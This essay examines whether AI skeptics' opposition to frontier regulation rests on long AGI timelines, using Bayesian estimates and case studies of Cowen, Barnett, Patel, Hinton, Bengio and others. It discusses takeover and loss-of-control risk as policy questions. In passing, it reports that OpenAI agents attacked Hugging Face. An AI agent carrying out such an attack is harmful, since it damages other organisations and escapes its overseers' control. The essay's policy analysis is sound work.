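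A long list of reasons that each seem sufficient deserves some suspicion, because the reasons may share an assumption. *A taxonomy of Cruxes* makes this point about technical papers that offer many fallback arguments. Ben might add that today's models are harmless and that legislators would see danger coming in time to act. Both claims are more plausible if AI is improving slowly, so the evidence that shortened his forecast should weaken them too. That evidence bears less on his doubt about the auditors.

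Carla opposes the bill because her AI company would have to pay for the audits. She says AGI is far off because that sounds like a better reason. Her forecast plays no part in her opposition, and she could replace it with any other respectable argument.

People in Carla's position are not always lying. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Is That Your True Rejection?*, argues that people often reject an idea at once because it sounds strange, then look for a justification and stop at the first one that seems respectable. Yudkowsky, who writes about superintelligence and has no doctorate, doubted critics who said they would listen to someone with a PhD. Critics of Eric Drexler, an early advocate of molecular nanotechnology, had demanded technical details and a doctorate. Drexler spent six years producing both, and Yudkowsky never heard that any of those critics had changed their minds. This is an anecdote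 from an interested party, but it shows how to test whether an objection is someone's real reason, by meeting it and seeing whether they change their mind.

After all three come to expect AGI in five years, Ana reconsiders while Ben and Carla still oppose the bill. An observer can't tell which of them was sincere without seeing how they respond to some other change. If the bill's sponsor had the state choose and pay the auditors, with money from a levy on developers, Ben would have no objection left and Carla would probably find a new one.

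### When an unchanged view proves little

If someone changes their forecast but keeps their policy view, we can conclude that they didn't need the old forecast to maintain that view only if three conditions hold. The new forecast must have crossed their own threshold for changing their view, the rule at issue must have stayed the same, and they must have had enough time to reconsider.

If the conditional risk is 0.1, early rules would prevent 30% of the harm, and a replacement law would take three years, the earlier decision model implies that a person should support early rules once their median forecast falls to about 11 years. Shortening the forecast from 40 years to 15 raises the benefit of early rules from 1.5 to 3.9, still less than their cost of 5. Shortening it from 15 years to 10 raises the benefit to 5.6, so this five-year revision should change the person's mind even though it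 is much smaller than the 25-year one.

An estimate can also change a lot without changing the policy conclusion if it stays above the threshold for action. One skeptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were much too high.

A person may also have shortened their forecast for a milestone that doesn't matter to their policy view. In the same study, the median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. A skeptic with these views could move their date for AI that does most office work 20 years earlier and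 still think dangerous AI is centuries away.

The first step is to check whether the forecast changed. It is doubtful that LeCun's did, though his timeline appears shorter. Hearing a different timeline is also not the same as believing it, as an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang illustrates. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they told randomly chosen groups among 2,440 American adults that AI able to replace workers across many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. The shorter timelines generally did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

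This experiment resembles the counterfactual test, with a large sample and randomly assigned forecasts, but it can't show what respondents would have wanted if they had adopted the new premise, because most of them never did. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that they hardly changed their own estimates of when jobs would disappear. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable. The policies were also about unemployment, and someone who isn't worried by a forecast of automation might respond differently to one about catastrophe.

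The test has to use the same rule throughout, because someone can keep opposing "regulation" while the specific rules they oppose change. Suppose a skeptic opposed mandatory safety reports in 2024 because AGI was distant, dropped that objection in 2025, and opposed a ban on recursive self-improvement in 2026. Newspapers would describe the skeptic as an opponent of AI regulation throughout, even though the shorter forecast had changed their view of safety reports. Someone could also make the opposite error by taking Ball's support for SB 53 as proof that a changed forecast had changed his position.

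After someone revises a forecast, a dated statement in which they discuss the same rule and still reject it is better evidence that they have reconsidered the rule than the passage of time. Someone who revised a forecast in November 2026 may not yet have thought about what it means for a bill they last discussed in 2024. No fixed period counts as enough time to reconsider. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the group's median estimate of catastrophe by 2100 moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%.

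Even when all these conditions hold, the test shows only that the policy conclusion did not depend on the forecast when the forecast changed. It may have depended on it earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who thinks that every great poet is a revolutionary and infers that Pablo Neruda, a revolutionary, must have been a great poet. By the time they see that this inference is invalid, they also believe that Neruda won the Nobel Prize in Literature and that its winners are great poets, so they keep their belief for a different reason. Similarly, a skeptic might have opposed a bill in 2023 only because they thought AGI was far off, then come to worry in 2025 that regulation would help China. Shortening their forecast in 2026 would not end their opposition, but shortening it in 2023 would have.

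A shorter forecast can even replace the old reason for opposing regulation with a new one that also depends on the forecast. Someone who thought it was too early for safety rules when they expected AGI in 30 years may think it is too late when they expect it in three.

In principle, an experimenter could test whether a forecast supports a policy conclusion by changing the forecast and holding the person's other beliefs fixed. The philosopher Kevin McCain defines basing a belief on a reason partly by whether intervening on the reason would change the belief while other causes are set aside. Outside an experiment, several beliefs can change at once. Six of the worried participants in the 2023 study lowered their estimates of the chance of catastrophe, and three of them credited the new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after GPT-4. GPT-4 also led many people to expect AGI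 sooner. A skeptic who saw both developments might have shortened their forecast and also become more confident that society would cope without new laws. The effects on the skeptic's view of regulation could cancel out, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the forecast had never mattered.

### How much an unchanged view should count

An unchanged view should shift an observer's estimate but not settle the question, because the inference can fail. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows roughly how large the shift should be.

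Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a skeptic's forecast carried their opposition. The forecast then shortens and the opposition stays the same. If the forecast did not carry the opposition, this was very likely, say 0.95, since the skeptic would change sides only for some unrelated reason. If the forecast did carry it, an unchanged view is less likely but quite possible, because the shift may not have crossed the skeptic's threshold. Let that probability be 0.4. The probability that the forecast carried the opposition is now

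(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

A fall from 0.5 to 0.30 in the probability that the forecast was essential is real evidence, but it leaves almost a one in three chance that the skeptic's opposition depended on the forecast. A larger revision is more informative. A change from 40 years to five would cross most plausible thresholds for changing the skeptic's view, so the probability of an unchanged view if the forecast was essential might drop from 0.4 to 0.1. The same calculation then gives a probability of about 0.10 that the forecast was essential. If the forecast never moved, an unchanged view has a probability of 0.95 either way, and the estimate stays at 0.5. LeCun's record fits this last case, so his steady opposition is little evidence of whether it depended on a long timeline.

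The starting estimate also matters. If a skeptic had written plainly that the distance to AGI was the reason to reject a bill, an observer might start at 0.8. If the skeptic's opposition then stayed the same, the estimate would fall to 0.63 after the smaller forecast shift and to 0.30 after the larger one. Later interviews in which the skeptic repeats the same opposition add little evidence, because a shift too small to cross their threshold in March will still be too small in June.

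A change of policy view would be stronger evidence. With even starting odds and the figures for the smaller shift, such a change has a probability of 0.6 if the opposition depended on the forecast and 0.05 if it did not, which raises the estimated probability that it did to about 0.92. But it is easy to set the 0.05 too low. Reasoning models gave people grounds to expect AGI sooner, but they also made AI-assisted cyberattacks easier to imagine, which could by itself change someone's mind about regulation. If that raised the 0.05 to 0.3, the estimate would be only 0.67.

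The inputs to these calculations are all guesses. The calculations are useful mainly because an observer has to estimate how likely a skeptic would have been to keep the same policy view if the forecast had mattered. Observers who skip that step will tend to assume the probability was zero for every skeptic whose view didn't change.

### Whether the conclusion is true

The test concerns why a person holds a belief, and a belief can be true even if the reason given for it no longer holds. If AGI turns out to be five years away, Ana has lost her argument against the audit bill, but the bill may still be a bad one. Carla may be right that the audits would cost more than they are worth, even if her reasons for saying so are selfish. Ben may be right that the auditors would be too timid, and a supporter of the bill who shows that all three had the wrong timeline still has to answer his objection.

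The test affects how much weight outsiders should give a skeptic's authority. Many people can't judge a bill on frontier AI themselves, so they defer to a famous AI researcher who opposes it, assuming the researcher knows where the technology is heading. If the researcher's forecast shortens dramatically and the opposition doesn't change, the opposition probably rests on something else, such as a low opinion of government agencies. The researcher may be right about that too, but training neural networks doesn't make someone an expert on government agencies.

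## Reasons for opposing regulation that survive a short timeline

On April 16, 2025, the day OpenAI released o3, the economist Tyler Cowen announced that AGI had arrived. Cowen teaches at George Mason University and co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution. He had opposed general rules for AI in 2023, and in 2026 he still opposed having the government slow it down. Because he thinks AGI is already here, his opposition must rest on reasons other than a long timeline.

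Many opponents of frontier regulation think that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, that delay would lead to more deaths and less wealth, that China would gain, or that regulation would put too much power in too few hands. Expecting AGI sooner doesn't affect these reasons equally, and it can strengthen some of them.

### Tyler Cowen: AGI without much social change

Cowen was skeptical of AI catastrophe before GPT-4. In a December 2022 talk, quoted in *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023), he called it an interesting historical question why the effective altruism movement had combined worry about such a catastrophe with its work on malaria.

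Cowen (2023) opposed regulation on the grounds that nobody can foresee what AI will do, not that AGI was distant. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, he called AI a transformational advance and compared it to the printing press, which made the scientific revolution possible but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He argued that nobody foresaw either result when printing began, and concluded that America should "take the plunge".

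That autumn Cowen told a Senate forum what he wanted from Congress. In *New laws to regulate AI would be premature*, he asked for more visas for skilled foreigners, faster science funding and quicker permits for chip factories. He thought existing agencies could handle an AI that gives medical advice, but he did not want the country to license or regulate AI services as such "at the moment". He would consider more general rules once people knew what AI was best for, the industry had settled down, the risks were better known, and it was clear whether American companies had kept their lead over China.

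AGI could arrive without any of those conditions being met. By Cowen's account, it arrived about a year and a half later, while the industry was still changing fast and the contest with China was undecided.

Tyler Cowen's test for AGI was informal. In *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), he told readers to ask o3 lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. In a follow-up, quoted in *AGI, really?* (2025), he granted that fairly simple questions could still trick the model, and he didn't mind if other people didn't call it AGI. Gary Marcus objected to Cowen's use of the label in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy* (2025), calling the argument "half-assed" and complaining that Cowen rarely mentions skeptical researchers or economists.

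| Date | Cowen on AI | Cowen on rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2023 | A transformational advance with unforeseeable effects | "Take the plunge" |
| Autumn 2023 | Best uses and risks still unclear | No licensing or general AI rules for now |
| April 2025 | o3 is AGI | — |
| February 2026 | Little change to the world in five years, radical change in 10 to 15 | Prefers Trump's AI policies to the Democrats', would keep chip export controls |
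| March 2026 | — | The government should not brake, because rivals won't |

Cowen fits the pattern more closely than the other five people considered here, but not exactly. In his 2023 essay, he gave no date for AGI and dismissed long-range prediction, so his 2025 announcement was not a shortened forecast in the sense applied to LeCun.

Cowen also doesn't think AGI matters much by itself. He wrote in April 2025 that it was "not much of a social event per se", because people would take a long time to learn to use it properly. In *AI With a Western Soul (with Tyler Cowen)*, a February 2026 interview on the podcast The Long Game, he estimated that slow-changing sectors such as government, universities and nonprofits make up almost half of the economy, so he put radical change 10 to 15 years away, between about 2036 and 2041. His timeline for the milestone he cares about is therefore still fairly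 long, and his steady opposition is weaker evidence than his remark about o3 suggests.

### Matthew Barnett: a forecast that already included regulation

Matthew Barnett, who researches AI forecasting, had a reputation for long timelines. In April 2022 he offered to bet against people who expected advanced AI soon. That December, in *Updating my AI timelines*, he wrote that his views had changed substantially.

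His first reason was that language models seemed closer to human-level reasoning than he had believed. He had expected them to struggle with long chains of inference, in which one mistake can ruin the result, but using ChatGPT convinced him that this was not a strong barrier. He attributed this change of mind to his own earlier ignorance, not to a leap in capability. He had also built a forecasting model, which gave a median of 2037. He didn't trust it much, but he trusted it more than his intuition, which had favored much later dates.

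Barnett had also thought more about AI speeding up AI research, and he no longer dismissed the possibility that companies might soon spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training. He also noticed that almost everyone else was shortening their forecasts, except a few holdouts and those who already expected AI within 5 to 15 years. He gave this less weight because of the bandwagon effect, but still thought he should shorten his own forecast.

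His new median for transformative AI was 2047, and the most likely single year was around 2035. He defined transformative AI by the first year in which world output grows more than 30% above its previous peak, or by an event of similar importance. He wrote that AI could be competent, general and dangerous well before that, so his timeline for AGI might be much shorter.

Barnett revised his forecast partly because he had imagined that regulation would delay transformative AI by 20 years and now thought 3 to 10 years more reasonable. This change would have moved his forecast earlier even if his view of the technology had stayed the same. Leaving out coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that he was fundamentally wrong, he would have bet weakly on transformative AI before 2039, eight years earlier than his median.

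The discussion under the post gave reasons to consider different kinds of regulation separately. One commenter expected regulation to slow AI's spread through the economy without much delaying the arrival of dangerous AI. For example, a law that stops AI from replacing doctors would hold back growth, but a company could still train a model capable of mass harm. Another commenter thought that even a worldwide 100% tax on AI chips would delay AGI by only months. The tax would halve the number of chips a budget buys, but the commenter estimated that effective computing power was doubling more than once a year.

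In September 2023, in an EA Forum debate about pausing AI, Barnett argued against an indefinite pause. He thought that enforcing one worldwide would require a dangerously powerful international authority, and that a pause would deny people AI's benefits. He had already shortened his forecast by then, but his 2022 post had predicted regulation without arguing against it, so his case doesn't show earlier opposition surviving the change.

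### Four people who do not fit

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was one of the holdouts Barnett named. He had not shortened his forecast by the end of 2022, so his case can't show whether opposition to regulation survives a shorter timeline.

Forethought reports that Ege Erdil's estimates for when AI will be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs have moved earlier since 2023, but it also uses Erdil's median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work as its example of a long timeline. To fit the pattern, Erdil would also need to have objected to the same frontier rules before and after revising the forecast. In 2025 Erdil and Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, but this commercial interest doesn't show that Erdil objected to those rules.

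François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to be easy for people and hard for language models. When o3 did well on them in December 2024, he called it a breakthrough but said it was not AGI. He had changed his mind about what AI models could do, which is a separate question from what the law should require.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and prominent opponent of AI regulation, didn't base his opposition on a forecast of when AGI will arrive. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argues that AI is code that people own and control, and that it has no evolved drive to survive or kill. If that is right, it would still be right if AGI arrived soon.

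### The claim that catastrophe is unlikely

LeCun and Cowen also arrive at a low conditional risk, but for different reasons than Andreessen. LeCun trusts engineers to build in guardrails. Cowen is agnostic. He thinks every specific scenario for AI is unlikely, including the one in which it kills everyone, and that people who argue about such scenarios for long enough wrongly come to believe the future is predictable. In his view, they also become more pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than progress.

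A post on Stanford's Book Haven blog quotes Tyler Cowen as saying he was never convinced that AI would destroy the world. When asked about loss of control on The Long Game, he answered that "humans have never controlled the world". He compared researchers who resign from AI companies over safety to employees of an early electricity company who resign because it has no plan to stop people from using electricity to kill. He worries more about an ugly political reaction, which he expects when highly paid lawyers and consultants lose their incomes.

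Being agnostic about the future does not imply that catastrophe is unlikely, though. If 100 futures are equally likely and 10 of them are catastrophic, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, even though each future has only a 1% chance. Some predictions about a technology are also short-term. An engineer in 1950 could have said that a particular reactor was likely to melt down, even though nobody could have said how nuclear power would change politics. Frontier laws mostly deal with short-term questions like the engineer's, such as whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen.

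Cowen anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replied that the long period of American safety and slow technological change was ending anyway, so staying on the ground was not an option. He also supports work on making AI do what people intend, and has funded some of it. His reply is a reason not to halt AI development, but it leaves open whether AI systems should be inspected before they are released.

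More recently he has challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that an investor could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, answers that they have been doing so, and that they mostly advised buying. They recommended Nvidia shares, or a job at Anthropic with stock. They expect AI to transform the economy and see a real chance that it will cause human extinction, but unless that chance is very high, only the first belief should much affect how they invest. Nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die, so a calm stock market is weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

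In the earlier decision model, someone who is sure that AGI would pose negligible risk can shorten their forecast by decades and still oppose the same rules. It is harder to stay sure if AGI comes soon, because that leaves less time for safety research. Cowen avoids part of this problem by using a definition of AGI that includes o3. By that definition, AGI has existed since April 2025 without a catastrophe. But this is evidence about systems like o3, and the people he disagrees with mainly fear much stronger ones.

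His calm also depends on a forecast he gave The Long Game, that AI would never improve itself at great speed without people steering it. METR's estimate that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research does not refute him, since people still direct that work. If progress continued without people directing it, he would have to reconsider the risk, regardless of what he said about AGI in 2025.

### The cost of delay

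Cowen favored growth long before he became interested in language models. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*, recorded in 2018, he argued that society should maximize sustainable economic growth. If growth had been one percentage point lower over the past thousand years, he said, we would all be living in extreme poverty. He added that happiness surveys understate the value of wealth because they leave out the dead, including people who died because nobody had invented the medicine they needed.

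Applied to AI, this becomes an argument that every year of delay means more deaths. Cowen told The Long Game's hosts that they, or certainly their children, would live to 98. Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 that any deceleration of AI would lead to deaths. Even Winter and Bullock, who understand the appeal of strict early rules, warn in *Radical Optionality* that such rules could delay AI's help with pressing social problems and drive development to countries with less oversight.

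The output lost to a delay depends on how much AI speeds up growth. Cowen expects human bottlenecks to limit the increase in annual growth to about half a percentage point, from 2% to 2.5%, according to *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). If a rule postponed that increase by one year, output in every later year would be about 0.5% lower. Assuming a catastrophe would destroy all of that output, the rule would be worth having if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point.

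At 30% growth, Barnett's threshold for transformative AI, the same one-year delay would leave output about 22% lower for as long as the boom lasted. If the loss were permanent, the rule would have to reduce risk by 22 percentage points to be worth it. The required reduction is smaller, because no economy can grow at 30% forever and the delayed one would eventually catch up. Still, people who expect explosive growth have much more reason to fear delay than Cowen does.

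Cowen's other views also weaken the argument. If institutions will take 10 to 15 years to absorb what AI can do, a few months' delay in developing better models should hardly postpone the benefits. In the 2018 interview he endorsed making civilization more stable as one of three central questions for society, alongside growth and the environment, and he gave the welfare of future people the same weight as ours. By those values, losing some progress to a delay is much less bad than extinction, which would eliminate everything that would have followed. He expects humanity to last for centuries but not for 50,000 years, which somewhat limits that loss.

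The delays that companies have offered are very short. In late 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would not use any model that advances the frontier for research on more capable AI until 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability, which would make the total delay 84 days. On Cowen's growth figures, that delay would reduce later output by about 0.1%, and probably less, because customers could use each model in the meantime. Häggström thinks the offer is far too small to make anyone safe. He compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop.

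In August 2026 a friend asked Cowen what could stop or significantly slow AI, and he answered "Not much". If he is right, regulation would do little for safety but also little harm to growth. The arguments that regulation would be futile and that it would be ruinous therefore weaken each other.

People who expect large benefits from AGI may reasonably become more opposed to slowing it as it gets closer, because delay does more harm when AI is about to cure diseases. But a shorter timeline alone doesn't settle whether to slow AI, because the danger is closer too. At a discount rate of 3%, a benefit or catastrophe five years away counts about twice as much as one 30 years away.

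### Competition with China

One argument against regulation is that American rules would slow American developers but not Chinese ones, which would either give China more power or expose the world to the same dangers from Chinese AI instead. Cowen asked in 2023 whether America should wait and get a "more Chinese" version of the problem of aligning AI with human intentions. He saw no prospect of international cooperation.

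The same argument appears in the subtitle of Tyler Cowen's March 2026 column *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, listed on his Free Press page. According to the subtitle, the government will be tempted to slow AI development, but "our enemies won't". In his 2023 essay, Andreessen also treats Chinese dominance of AI as the greatest risk.

Supporters of a federal moratorium on state AI laws also cite China. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* calls this "a handy argument" for AI companies, which can use it to fight regulation and to ask for bailouts and energy subsidies. The companies' interest in the argument doesn't make it false.

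Cowen himself gave a better reply less than four weeks before his column, on a podcast hosted by Jake Sullivan and Jon Finer, who had helped design the Biden administration's limits on chip exports to China. Sullivan asked about the theory that the first country to reach some threshold of AI capability would gain a decisive advantage. Cowen said such a lead would last two or three years, during which the United States would probably do very little. China would then catch up, he said, and the two countries would be back where they started "at a higher level of destructiveness".

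He did not think anyone could keep a big lead. He expected Chinese models to stay about a year behind, partly because Chinese developers train them on the outputs of American ones, and he thought China's advantage in energy might make up the difference. He also gave a 10% chance that the Chinese government would reject AI as too subversive.

These views are consistent with the column if falling behind would hurt America more than being ahead helps it, and Cowen said he would be extremely uncomfortable if China were ahead. But if China is a year behind, a rule that delays American developers by three months still leaves them ahead. The China argument is therefore strong against a long pause that only America observes, but weak against requiring developers to publish a safety framework. It also supports some frontier rules, such as SB 1047's protections against theft, which would have made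 it harder for China to catch up by stealing a model.

Of these reasons, a shorter timeline is most likely to strengthen the concern that regulation could slow a developer enough to lose the lead. If AGI is 30 years away, losing a year now will hardly affect who builds it first, but if it is two years away, it might. Someone who thinks building AGI first gives a decisive advantage could therefore shorten their forecast from 30 years to two and rationally oppose regulation more firmly.

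Opponents of regulation who say the race is urgent because AI will reach a decisive threshold can hardly call the risk of catastrophe negligible. Sullivan, who is also skeptical of the threshold theory, explained that its proponents expect the leading country to use AI to sabotage everyone else's, such as by disrupting the training of rival models. Cowen answered "Good luck with that", since China could disconnect its systems. If Cowen is wrong and AI does become powerful enough to hold back a nuclear-armed rival, it would also be extremely dangerous in the hands of a reckless company, or out of anyone's control.

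### Concentrated power

The last reason is that regulation would create a power worse than the danger. Whoever decides which companies may train or release the most capable AI could favor friends, silence critics or protect existing firms from competition. In May 2023, Cowen argued in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* that people worried about AI were too willing to reduce freedom and "empower the state" because of a risk that was far from certain. Barnett extends the same fear to the whole world in objecting to an indefinite pause, and both Ball and LeCun worry about companies capturing the rules.

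Some libertarians would limit the government to enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock attribute this position, known as "permissionless innovation", to the writer Adam Thierer.

Critics answer that power over AI is already concentrated. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to an essay in which Amodei called for slower AI development and proposed a plan for regulating the industry. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning the competition, preparing to sell shares to the public and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. If governments make no rules, executives like Amodei, whom voters cannot remove, will decide how fast AI develops and which risks are acceptable.

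Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run OpenAI and SpaceX, reacted favorably to Amodei's plan. An opponent of regulation could take their approval as a warning that large companies expect to benefit. Karpf is just as suspicious of the companies but wants to take power away from them, which is hard to do without giving some to a government.

How much power a government gains depends on the rule. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) outlines an essay in which Amodei proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside AI companies with an employee's access, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. An evaluator with that access can find out what a company is doing but needs no authority to forbid it. A speed limit requires someone to decide which research it covers and when it should end.

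Even people who favor restraint face that problem. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) treats safe development as dependent on progress in safety research, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain AI development. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes independently of it, wants restraint when safety requires it. Whoever decides when safety requires it will have the kind of power that Cowen and Barnett fear.

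A shorter timeline gives everyone more reason to worry about who holds power over AI, but it doesn't settle whether governments or companies deserve more distrust. A machine that can do most of the work in an economy would give whoever controls it far more power than a chatbot does, whether that is a regulator or the company that owns it. If AGI is only a few years away, courts and elections will have little time to correct a badly designed agency, and rivals will have little time to catch up with a dominant company. Someone who fears both could reasonably support audits and oppose licensing, regardless of when they expect AGI.

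## People who changed both views, and people who changed neither

Ball and Cowen kept much of their opposition to regulation while expecting powerful AI soon. This is evidence about their reasons only if other people do change their policy views when their forecasts change. If nobody does, keeping the same views is normal, and it would be unfair to conclude that skeptics in particular were insincere about timelines. Among the people worth comparing them with, some shortened their forecasts and came to favor strong measures, while others want regulation even though they think AGI is far off.

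### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and told the New York Times that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years or more away. Within days he posted a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, but said he wasn't very confident in it.

Yoshua Bengio gave a similar account to a US Senate subcommittee that July. He said he and other leading researchers had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, and now thought it might take a few years or a couple of decades. The possibility that it would take only five years worried him most, because he thought society would need longer to prepare.

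Their policy views changed at about the same time. In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hinton didn't sign it, because he thought Chinese researchers would carry on if Americans stopped. Both endorsed SB 1047 in 2024. In October 2025 both signed a call to ban developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

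In his testimony, Bengio wanted governments to hurry because his forecast meant there might be little time. Hinton had a second reason as well. He had come to believe that digital intelligence has an advantage over brains, because thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and share it at once, while people pass on knowledge slowly through language. That belief makes AI seem more dangerous as well as closer.

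The earlier decision model shows why it is hard to tell whether a shorter forecast or a higher risk estimate changed someone's mind about regulation. Suppose a replacement law would take three years, and someone starts with a median forecast of 40 years and a conditional risk of 0.1, which puts the benefit of early rules at 1.5. If only the forecast changes, falling to 12.5 years, the benefit rises to 4.6, just short of the 5 needed to justify the rules. If only the conditional risk changes, doubling to 0.2, the benefit is 3. If both change, the benefit is 9.2, and the person should support the rules. They could then truthfully name either change as the one that persuaded them.

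Hinton and Bengio also had less to retract than LeCun or Ball would have. Before 2023 there were hardly any frontier regulation bills to oppose, and neither man had campaigned against such regulation. Their cases show that eminent AI researchers can shorten their forecasts and then demand strong rules, but not that a public opponent of those rules would do the same.

### Faster progress and calls to slow down

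Two people who already took AI catastrophe seriously called for stronger measures in 2026 as progress sped up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that investing in safety was not enough and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly. The first of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. He has not endorsed a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

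In a November interview with Patel (2026), Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while its developers were still making it, and slowing down would then be too risky for the developers even if they saw it going wrong. He said the danger used to be hypothetical but was now severe over the next 6 to 12 months.

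These cases are good evidence that expecting powerful AI sooner can change which policies a person calls for. They are weaker evidence about skeptics, because Amodei and Christiano already thought powerful AI could be very dangerous. For someone with that belief, a shorter forecast is the main thing missing from the case for drastic action.

A shorter forecast can also make worried people give up on regulation. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that some people in AI safety had lost hope of a policy solution because disaster seemed so close. They call this defeatist and premature, and report in the same issue that California had just proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI companies. People who lose hope in this way have shortened their forecasts and support regulation less than they did, but they are no less afraid of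 AI.

### Dwarkesh Patel's unfinished case

Dwarkesh Patel would be an ideal test because his forecast shortened sharply after he had criticized regulation at length. In July 2025 he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. On November 13, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier that year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expected it by 2030 and thought it could come as early as 2027.

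AI's progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. Patel argues that AI research should suit AI systems as well as proving theorems does, because AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes a model smarter or cheaper to train, and they can measure that. He thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that automated research would then compress a great deal of progress into one year.

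Patel set out his policy view in March in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Patel took this as a warning about how officials would use a law written specifically for AI. He argued that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are so vague that a government could use them to ban a model that criticized its tariffs or refused to help it spy on citizens. He called AI safety advocates naive for wanting such a law, and criticized Anthropic for opposing a moratorium on state AI regulation.

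Patel supported some rules. He wanted to ban specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and to limit how the government could use AI. He also accepted that safety measures put a company at a disadvantage unless its competitors adopt them too, and that regulation could help with this. But he did not know how to design a regulator that a would-be despot could not abuse.

None of this depends on a long timeline, but Patel named a crux that his later forecast affects. He trusted private companies with AI partly because he expected many of them to compete at every level of the industry. He agreed that AI should not be in private hands if a single company could use its lead to build robot armies and superhuman hackers and take over the world. A year of extremely fast automated research might give one company that kind of lead. So by his own account, his November forecast gave him a reason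 to reconsider the view he held in March.

In September, between those two essays, Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause, quoting Patel's description of the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Patel replied that pausing then would make an AI takeover more likely. He asked what the pause would be for and warned that companies would keep accumulating computing power during it. But he said he would support a pause to make sure the AI systems about to set off an intelligence explosion were well monitored, aligned with human intentions, and able to align their successors.

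Two months later, he thought systems like that might be only months away, so his condition for supporting a pause was closer to being met, but this doesn't show that he changed his mind about pausing. He also said his forecast had changed during the three months before the November essay, so he may already have been revising it when he answered Sanders. Until he discusses a pause or a regulator again in light of the new forecast, we can't tell whether it affected his policy view.

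Later in November, Patel brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they agreed that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it might need a global treaty. The difference in their forecasts mattered only to whether to pause, which Erdil still thought it was too early to do.

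### Long timelines without opposition to rules

Gary Marcus doubts that AGI is near but still wants strict rules for AI companies. He called *AI 2027* a "work of fiction", according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In late 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that by the end of 2027 AI would still fail at least three of ten hard tasks, one of which was writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

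Yet Marcus signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. That May he told the Senate that the government should review AI systems for safety before their wide release, much as it reviews drugs, and he called for a dedicated agency. He argued that a chatbot that makes things up, and whose developers cannot explain or control it, can spread false medical advice or help a criminal even if it is nowhere near human intelligence. Like the people with long timelines whom Toner describes, Marcus bases his case on present harms, but the review he proposed would also apply to the most capable models.

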